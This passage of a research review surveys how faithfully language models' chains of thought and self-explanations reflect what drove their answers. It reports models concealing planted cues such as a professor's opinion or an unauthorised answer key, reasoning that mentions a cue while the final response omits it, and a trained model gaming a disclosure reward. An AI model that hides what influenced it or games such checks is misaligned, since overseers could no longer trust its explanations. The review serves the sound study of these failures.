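| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel (%) |
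|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The professor's opinion had the second-lowest rate with one method and the highest with the other. The keyword search probably explains most of this difference, since a model can mention a professor without saying that the opinion changed its answer. For R1, the two methods gave 74.8% and 94.8%, while Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 39%. These numbers are more useful for comparing models within one study than for measuring how faithful a model is.

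People who see only the final response learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of cases and the final response in about 28.6%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in the reasoning in 93% of cases and never in the final response. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a short final response leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Is leaving out a cue the same as being unfaithful?

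Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving a cue out of a rationale often doesn't make the rationale inaccurate. A short text can't list everything that influenced a model, so the rationale may just be incomplete. They tested three small Llama and Gemma models and found that when a cue switched a model's answer, the chain of thought failed to mention the cue at least 80% of the time. They then looked for other signs that these chains reflected how the model reached its answer.

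In one experiment, they sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would acknowledge the cue:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the cued answer, c is how many of those acknowledged the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's opinion as the cue, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. For other cues, extra attempts barely helped.

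Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign of incompleteness, but the formula produces an increase whenever a model occasionally acknowledges the cue. If 16 of 128 responses acknowledge it, faithful@16 is already 0.90, yet a user normally reads only one response, and seven out of eight leave the cue out.

Their strongest evidence comes from transplanting the reasoning. They took chains written in the presence of a cue that did not mention it, placed them after the original question without the cue, and measured how the probability of the cued answer changed:

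indirect effect = p(cued answer given original question, cued chain) − p(cued answer given original question, original chain)

When the cue was the professor's opinion, the effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three datasets. The chains therefore carried part of the cue's influence to the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards. In the temple-mound example, an argument for Hohokam could have made the model more likely to answer "Hohokam". But readers would not learn that the professor's opinion had prompted the argument, and they would need to know that to judge whether to trust it.

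The size of the problem is also uncertain because the model that judged whether a chain mentioned the cue was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Two of the other tests gave similar results when the researchers kept only chains that contained none of the cue's words.

### Explanations that help predict behavior

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead starts from the idea that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets. Typical tasks were to predict whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave a company.

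1. The model answers one case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar real case from the same dataset, with at most two features changed, such as the patient's age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case and its answer, and predicts how the first model will answer the new case.
4. The predictor does this again with the explanation added.

The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

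NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%, a gain of 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6. This is an NSG of 36.5%, the highest of the 18 models. Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest, at 11.0%.

| Model family | NSG from smallest to largest model (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | 11.0, 15.8, 24.2, 29.2, 33.9, 35.6 |
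| Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion parameters | 17.5, 36.5, 33.7, 34.9 |
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 | 32.8, 34.3, 34.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8, 33.8, 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Pro | 30.8, 28.4 |

Among very small models, larger ones explain themselves better, but beyond a modest size the improvement is not consistent. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that always chose the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B, more than twice the measured 35.6%.

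Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one unrelated to how the model decided. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models have some special knowledge of their own decisions, but not much. For GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models', so almost nine-tenths of the gain did not require this knowledge.

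Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women. On such moral dilemmas, NSG averaged only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes cases. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%, which means its explanations made the predictions worse.

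### Why both results can be true

A planted-cue test checks whether a rationale mentions one particular influence when that influence changed the answer, while NSG measures how much an explanation reveals on average about the ordinary features of a case. A model's explanations can accurately show that a patient's age and chest pain matter to its diagnoses, yet omit that a professor's opinion changed its answer to an exam question.

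An average gain can still include many failures. Even with an NSG of 35%, about two-thirds of the predictors' original errors remain. The tasks also gave models no obvious reason to misreport how they decided, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does not establish whether its results apply to models that have one.

The same paper criticizes planted-cue tests because they work only when a cue can mislead the model, which the researchers expect to happen less often as models improve. But Young found that cues still changed 20% to 45% of answers on average, depending on the model, so the tests remain usable on many open models, though they reveal less about models that ignore the cues.

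### Do these tests suit language models at all?

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of their own answers. It makes three objections to tests that change the input and observe the output:

- **Randomness:** A model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, so a single run proves little.
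- **Sensitivity to wording:** Removing a comma can change an answer. A different answer after an edit may therefore not be a response to the meaning of the edit.
- **Unnatural inputs:** When researchers delete important words, a model may answer from its general knowledge or refuse to answer. Artificial text may also contain patterns that the model can exploit.

Researchers can measure randomness and sensitivity to wording, so these problems are reasons to improve the tests instead of abandoning them. Chua and Evans compared the effect of their cues with how often answers changed anyway, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated how far random variation limits NSG. Repeated runs and harmless control edits would help other tests in the same way.

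The objection about unnatural inputs applies most strongly to tests that delete words or insert random ones, including the one by Atanasova and colleagues. It applies less to NSG, which uses real cases from existing datasets. The position paper sets simulatability aside in a footnote without assessing it in detail, and it reports no experiments of its own. It also accepts that when removing the supposedly decisive words leaves the answer unchanged, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

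The paper also argues that real introspection is unlikely because models have no access to the process that produces their answers. The small advantage of models' own explanations is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. This advantage appeared even in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write hidden reasoning that they could consult.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that consistent outputs do not prove that an explanation is faithful, however well the inputs are designed. When they ran several existing tests on the same 11 open language models and five tasks, the results often conflicted. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It estimates each contribution by hiding different combinations of tokens and seeing how the model's output changes. This is closer to the model's internal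 workings than checking the text alone, but they do not claim that it measures faithfulness.

### Which tests cover both kinds of rationale?

Most of these tests have results for only one side, or use different methods on the two.

| Test | Models fine-tuned to explain | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the input | T5-Base | No known results |
| Shared input words | T5-Base, using gradients | 11 open models, using CC-SHAP |
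| Inserted words | T5-Base | The same 11 open models |
| Planted cues | Llama 70B, fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | Many models, with and without reasoning training |
| Predicting answers to similar cases (NSG) | No known results | 18 models |

The inserted-word test comes closest to covering rationales from both prompted and fine-tuned models with a single procedure. But the prompted models also differ from T5 in size and training, so a difference in scores would not isolate the effect of prompting. The closest results to NSG for T5 are its LAS and RQ scores, but those concern the same question, while NSG concerns a similar one.

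Chua and Evans used the planted-cue test to compare two versions of Llama 70B. The original acknowledged the professor's opinion almost 0% of the time, while a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning did so 48% of the time. When the cue was the black squares, the fine-tuned version acknowledged it only 9% of the time. Its training examples came from another model, so these results do not show what training on human rationales would do.

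## Does fine-tuning make rationales more faithful than prompting does?

When researchers adapted the same models both ways, neither prompting nor fine-tuning consistently produced more faithful rationales. Ordinary fine-tuning on a task can weaken the link between a small model's reasoning and its answers. Training aimed at a faithfulness test raises the score on that test, but the gain carries over only partly to other tests and tasks.

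### Early answering

Early answering, a test that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks whether a model needs its chain of thought to reach its answer. Researchers cut the reasoning short, make the model answer immediately, and see whether the answer changes. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used it to give each rationale a score:

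1. Show the model the question with more and more steps of its own reasoning.
2. Each time, record the probability it gives to the answer it reached after the full reasoning.
3. Plot these probabilities against the fraction of the reasoning shown.
4. Take the area above the curve, which is 1 minus the area below it.

One of their examples asks for 5!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 5. The table adds invented probabilities that two models assign to the answer "120".

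| Last step shown | Model that needs the steps | Model that knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| So the final answer is 120 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If straight lines join the points, the first model scores 1 − ⅓ · (0.25 + 0.60 + 0.95) = 0.40 and the second scores 0.05, although both wrote the same correct reasoning.

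### The same models, prompted and fine-tuned

Ley and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, so differences in model size don't confound the results as they do in most earlier comparisons. They used algebra problems (AQuA), logic questions (LogiQA) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

Both methods used rationales that the model itself had written for training questions. In one version, the model wrote one rationale per question. In another, it wrote ten and the researchers kept the one with the highest early-answering score. For prompting, they put a few of these rationales in the prompt, using either an unselected set or only the most faithful ones. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on all of them or only on the most faithful share. As a baseline, they also used correct answers without any reasoning.

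Each cell gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent, then its faithfulness score.

| Examples | AQuA, prompted | AQuA, fine-tuned | LogiQA, prompted | LogiQA, fine-tuned | TruthfulQA, prompted | TruthfulQA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 0.64 | – | 47 / 0.40 | – | 64 / 0.30 | – |
| Answers only | 56 / 0.64 | 60 / 0.65 | 48 / 0.44 | 38 / 0.38 | 69 / 0.33 | 83 / 0.35 |
| One rationale, unselected | 55 / 0.67 | 57 / 0.62 | 48 / 0.40 | 46 / 0.49 | 65 / 0.32 | 65 / 0.29 |
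| One rationale, most faithful | 57 / 0.67 | 58 / 0.62 | 54 / 0.47 | 43 / 0.51 | 74 / 0.30 | 63 / 0.32 |
| Best of ten, unselected | 59 / 0.66 | 61 / 0.66 | 43 / 0.46 | 45 / 0.48 | 78 / 0.30 | 61 / 0.36 |
| Best of ten, most faithful | 59 / 0.67 | 58 / 0.64 | 48 / 0.46 | 45 / 0.51 | 70 / 0.30 | 62 / 0.35 |

The margins of error are about 5 points for accuracy and 0.02 to 0.03 for faithfulness, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. The team also ran four versions that used only rationales with correct answers. Averaged over all eight versions with rationales and all three datasets, faithfulness was about 0.47 with prompting and 0.48 with fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, and about 0.43 and 0.45 for Llama. For both models, faithfulness was slightly higher with prompting on AQuA and slightly higher with fine-tuning on the other two datasets.

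Fine-tuning helped most clearly on LogiQA, where it raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.40 to as much as 0.51. Training on unselected rationales already brought the score to 0.49, so choosing faithful examples added at most 0.02. On TruthfulQA, prompting with rationales raised average accuracy from 64% to 72% but barely changed faithfulness, while fine-tuning on them improved neither by much.

Llama's highest scores on AQuA and LogiQA came from fine-tuning on answers alone, which raised its LogiQA score from 0.41 to 0.65. The increase is hard to explain because that training contained no reasoning. It may reflect a change in how confidently the model answers rather than better rationales.

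Ley and colleagues also tried to shift Llama's internal activity in a direction associated with faithful rationales, with little success. More detailed instructions don't reliably help either. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested whether models' answers follow from intermediate results, including after researchers change those results. On one fact-checking dataset, Gemma-2 2B's score rose from 0.14 to 0.33 with a moderately detailed prompt, but was only 0.13 with the most detailed one. For most models, the most detailed prompt did no better than the moderately detailed one.

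### What a low score means

A low early-answering score shows that the model did not need the written steps, but it does not show that the steps misdescribe the model's reasons. Someone who has memorized that 5! is 120 can still explain correctly why it is. GPT-4 scored only 0.04 on TruthfulQA, where it answered 90% of the questions correctly. Ley and colleagues note that it did equally well without a chain of thought, so its early-answering score had to be low.

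The score therefore depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Given no examples, GPT-3.5 scored 0.64 on AQuA and 0.30 on TruthfulQA, a far larger gap than any between prompting and fine-tuning. A method could also raise the score simply by making the model worse at answering without reasoning.

A high score is also limited evidence of faithfulness. Some planted-cue tests found that a chain of thought can determine the answer and still omit the cue that influenced it, such as a professor's opinion. The last step of a rationale also often states the answer, so the model can copy it.

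Even so, early answering compares well with other metrics. In another 2025 study, Zaman and Srivastava edited models to create pairs of more and less faithful rationales, then checked whether each metric ranked them correctly. According to *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), early answering was among the most reliable.

### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a model to improve its answers in one field, without training it to explain them. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) studied how this affects the model's reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, everyday reading comprehension or GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Only the GSM8K training data included reasoning steps, because training on answers alone had not improved accuracy on GSM8K.

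After fine-tuning, all three models solved fewer GSM8K problems with step-by-step reasoning than they had before. The drop was generally larger for Llama than for GPT-4. In one problem, a trader buys wheat at $20 a bag, pays $2 a bag for transport, sells it at $30 a bag and makes a profit of $400. The original Llama correctly calculated that he sold 50 bags. A fine-tuned version left out the transport cost and got 40, then changed its answer to 29 and repeated "He must have sold 29 bags" over and over.

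The researchers also tested faithfulness by keeping the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the reasoning steps and removing the rest, replacing them with dots, or paraphrasing them. If the answer depends on the content of these later steps, it should often change when they are removed or replaced with dots, and stay the same when they are paraphrased.

Fine-tuning hardly affected the results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Llama's reasoning became less faithful by all three tests after training on the medical or reading questions. For example, its answers more often stayed the same when the researchers removed the later steps, and more often changed when they paraphrased the reasoning. Faithfulness also fell when they varied how many parameters they trained.

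Lobo and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs smaller changes to learn a new task. The decline may also have been smaller for GPT-4 because its answers already depended little on its written steps.

These results seem to conflict with Ley and colleagues' finding that training Llama on answers alone raised its early-answering score. But the two studies used different tasks, and one recorded whether the answer changed while the other recorded the answer's probability. Together, they do not support a general claim that fine-tuning makes reasoning less faithful. Apart from the worked solutions in GSM8K, neither study trained models on human explanations.

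One example also shows why the original model is an imperfect standard. When asked about a patient with a painful eye, Llama reasoned that the evidence pointed to herpes simplex keratitis but answered "herpes zoster keratitis". The fine-tuned version gave the same answer after ten nearly identical steps about pain and blurry vision. Its reasoning was worse, but the original model's reasoning did not support the answer either.

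### Training models to name the words that matter

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that language models generally show no systematic preference for faithful reasoning, so developers who want it may have to train for it. This training is difficult because nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful, and an explanation that is faithful for one model may be wrong for another.

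Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, got around this by building explanations from each model's own behavior. They worked with Tulu 2, a family of instruction-trained models, on sentiment analysis, natural language inference and news classification. For each text x, they hid one word w at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's prediction ŷ fell:

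influence of w = p(ŷ given x) − p(ŷ given x without w)

They then used the most influential word to write explanations in three styles. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, these were:

- **Attribution:** the word "hate"
- **Redaction:** the sentence with "hate" blacked out
- **Counterfactual:** "I love waking up early"

After training on 50,000 such examples, the model generated explanations of its predictions for new texts. An explanation passed if editing the text as the explanation indicated changed the prediction. The table shows the share of the 13-billion-parameter model's explanations that passed.

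| Style | Sentiment | Inference | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Redaction | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Scores rose in 15 of 18 cases when the 7-billion-parameter model was included. Training on correct labels instead of explanations gave little or no improvement in most cases.

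The trained model's score of 0.255 is fairly close to what one-word attributions can achieve, because hiding one word often can't change a prediction. Even explanations built from the most influential word passed only 30.4% of the time on a sample of the sentiment training data.

Transfer to new tasks depended on the explanation style. After learning attributions for sentiment, which name the important words, the model scored 0.072 higher on inference and 0.044 higher on news topics. The other two styles, blacking out important words and writing counterfactuals, did not transfer reliably. Within sentiment analysis, however, a model trained only on attributions also improved at the other two styles.

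Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had just learned tricks that suit the test. The model trained on sentiment tended to name words like "not" and "hate" for sentiment but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news, so it had not memorized a fixed list. But it may have learned which words usually matter for a task rather than which ones mattered to its own prediction. Comparing its choices with those of a different model would help show which it had learned.

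The method also covers only short explanations of simple classifications. Building a faithful chain of thought this way would be much harder, because each step must influence both the later steps and the answer.

### Rewarding models for disclosing influences

Reinforcement learning can handle free-text explanations, because it needs a way to score them but no model answers to copy. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted either a random word or someone's opinion into a question, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They then recorded two yes/no facts:

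- **Influence:** Did the insertion change the model's answer?
- **Mention:** Did the model's explanation mention the insertion?

The model earned a reward of 1 when the two matched and 0 otherwise. The usual planted-cue test differs because it counts only cues that changed the answer, so a model could pass that test by mentioning every cue.

To evaluate the result, the team used Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions changed the answer, and the model mentioned 40 of those and 10 of the others. Then:

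Phi-CCT = (40 · 40 − 10 · 10) / √(50 · 50 · 50 · 50) = 0.6

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and a test of social situations. The table shows Phi-CCT before and after training, on new questions from those datasets and on two datasets not used in training (ComVE and StrategyQA).

| Model | Insertion | Training datasets, new questions | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random word | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
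| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random word | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opinion | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains on familiar datasets are large. The paper's figures support its claim of consistent transfer to other datasets only for inserted opinions. With inserted random words, scores on unseen datasets stayed close to zero. The paper also reports slight transfer from one kind of insertion to the other in Llama (0.178), but its text and table give different directions for this transfer.

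Opinions may have transferred better because the model could learn to mention an opinion whenever it matched the answer, without detecting any influence on its own decision. This shortcut was possible because every inserted opinion favored a wrong answer and the model wrote its explanation after its answer. Readers would still benefit from the disclosure, but the same rule would not help with influences such as a random word, which can't be matched to an answer.

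Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, taught models to detect influences in some form. Models trained to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an insertion had changed their answer reached correlations above 0.66, but they still failed to mention the influence in their explanations.

Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways of gaming the reward. The trained models did not copy more of the question into their explanations, but they wrote shorter ones, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to name something irrelevant, but they also give readers less information.

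A third problem is that an explanation can earn the full reward just by containing the inserted word. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would want to do next. When the researchers inserted the odd word "tutorially" into one option, the model switched to the other, which was about making sure the directions were accurate. After training, the model explained that Remy would continue without worrying about whether the directions were accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward, although it did not identify the word as a reason for the answer and contradicted the answer itself.

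The training labels were also out of date, because the team based them on which insertions changed the original model's answers and did not update them as the model changed. The team acknowledges that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions moving toward the old labels instead of from better disclosure.

### Better faithfulness or only a better score?

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on one faithfulness test to see whether they improved on others. Each model wrote several chains of thought per question, and the researchers scored them with that test. They then either fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring chain or used preference training, which teaches a model to favor the highest-scoring chain over the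 lowest-scoring one.

Besides early answering, three tests change the chain of thought. One adds a mistake, one replaces the text with meaningless symbols, and one paraphrases it. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores on OpenBookQA. Higher scores are better except for paraphrasing, where the ideal is zero.

| Test used in training | Early answering | Added mistake | Symbols | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
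| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Added mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Symbols | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on the added mistakes test nearly doubled the score on that test, but it left the early answering score unchanged and made the paraphrasing score worse. Training on the symbols test raised the early answering score more than training on early answering did.

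Across all models and both training methods, scores on the other three tests improved in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If training affected those tests only randomly, about 36 cases on each dataset would improve. So the tests measure something in common, but a gain on one isn't enough to show that faithfulness improved in general.

The strongest evidence for a real improvement comes from a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, without changing the text, and checks whether the answer changes. Training on the four text-based tests improved results on this test in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the unlearning test improved the text-based scores in most cases. But all of these tests are indirect, and Sun and colleagues do not claim to have shown that any of them is valid.

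Their results also help explain why Ley and colleagues gained so little from fine-tuning on faithful examples. Fine-tuning on the best chains raised scores by 0.013 on average, while preference training raised them by 0.020. Training only on good examples gives a model no information about what made the rejected ones worse.

A more forceful approach is to make the answer depend on the reasoning. *CASE* calls a chain of thought faithful if the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. The method trains a model on three kinds of altered example:

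- The same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, which the model must follow.
- A question with a misleading hint and the original reasoning, where the model must keep the original answer.
- The reasoning without any question.

The method also prevents the model from directly accessing the question when it later writes an answer. Across three models and four benchmarks, its faithfulness scores were on average 37% higher than those of the strongest competing methods, and its accuracy remained competitive.

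Some of this gain arises because the training resembles the tests. One test swaps in different reasoning and checks whether the answer follows it. The method also cannot ensure that the text mentions everything that influenced the answer. A misleading hint can still shape the reasoning, and the model's internal representation of the reasoning can carry information from the question that a reader can't see.

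### What small models inherit from prompted rationales

Developers often combine prompting and fine-tuning. They prompt a large model, the teacher, to write rationales, keep those that end in the correct answer, and fine-tune a smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes this as the standard method.

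Flaws in the teacher's rationales can pass to the student. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 of GPT-3's rationales for StrategyQA and found that 42% gave no new information and 37% did not justify the answer. A student trained on such rationales can learn that answers and rationales are largely unrelated. It can also learn shortcuts from question to answer and ignore the rationale.

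The researchers changed both sides of the process. The teacher, a 20-billion-parameter model called GPT-NeoX, received the correct answer a\* and favored tokens that became more likely because of it. For each token t, the method adds to the usual log-probability the term

G(t) = log [p(t given a\*) / p(t given a′)]

where a′ is a wrong answer or no answer. Asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the ordinary teacher wrote that "The back is not a fruit". With the new method and a wrong answer for contrast, it wrote that the spine supports the body, so someone with back pain could not pick strawberries. In human ratings of 100 rationales, the score for new information rose from 0.65 to 0.82 and the score for supporting the answer from 0.48 to 0.63.

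The student, a 3-billion-parameter T5, also trained on rationales for wrong answers and had to give the answer each rationale supported. The same question now appeared with different answers, so the student could not rely on the question alone.

In this study's direct comparison, the prompted GPT-NeoX often scored much lower on simulatability than the fine-tuned students, even though it was almost seven times as large. But such scores reward rationales that give the answer away, and the students had learned from rationales written to support a known answer.

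A second test avoids part of this problem. The researchers randomly replaced half the tokens in each student's rationale and measured how much the student's accuracy fell. For a student trained on human explanations, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 1.1 points, so its answers depended little on its rationales. Students trained on the improved machine-written rationales depended on them more, and the training with wrong answers increased this dependence. In this study, training on human explanations therefore produced less faithful rationales than training on those from a carefully prompted model. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, probably because they could answer more questions without a rationale.

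A later paper, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025), targets such shortcuts by training the student both to answer from correct rationales and to repair faulty ones.

Giving the teacher the answer can make its students less accurate, however. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared students whose training differed only in whether the teacher had known the answer. Students of the informed teacher scored 16.2 points lower on a mathematics benchmark. Most of the harm came from chains that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it. Checking for correct answers does not catch these chains, because their answers are correct. An instruction to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The study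 measured accuracy, but a student that copies this habit would probably also do badly on the early-answering test, since the rest of its reasoning could not affect an answer it had already stated.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama (the student) on the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model (the teacher) and compared which sentences each attended to most while reading 128 of the teacher's reasoning chains. The two models agreed more after the fine-tuning than before, which suggests that the student had begun to process the reasoning somewhat like its teacher, beyond learning its wording. However, attention to a sentence does not prove that the sentence determines the answer.

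Fine-tuning on a teacher's rationales can also pass on its biases. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models fine-tuned on a reasoning teacher's output produced stereotypes in response to 10.50% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.91% for ordinary instruction-trained models. Filtering the teacher's rationales for correct answers may not remove these stereotypes, because a rationale can contain one and still end in the right answer.
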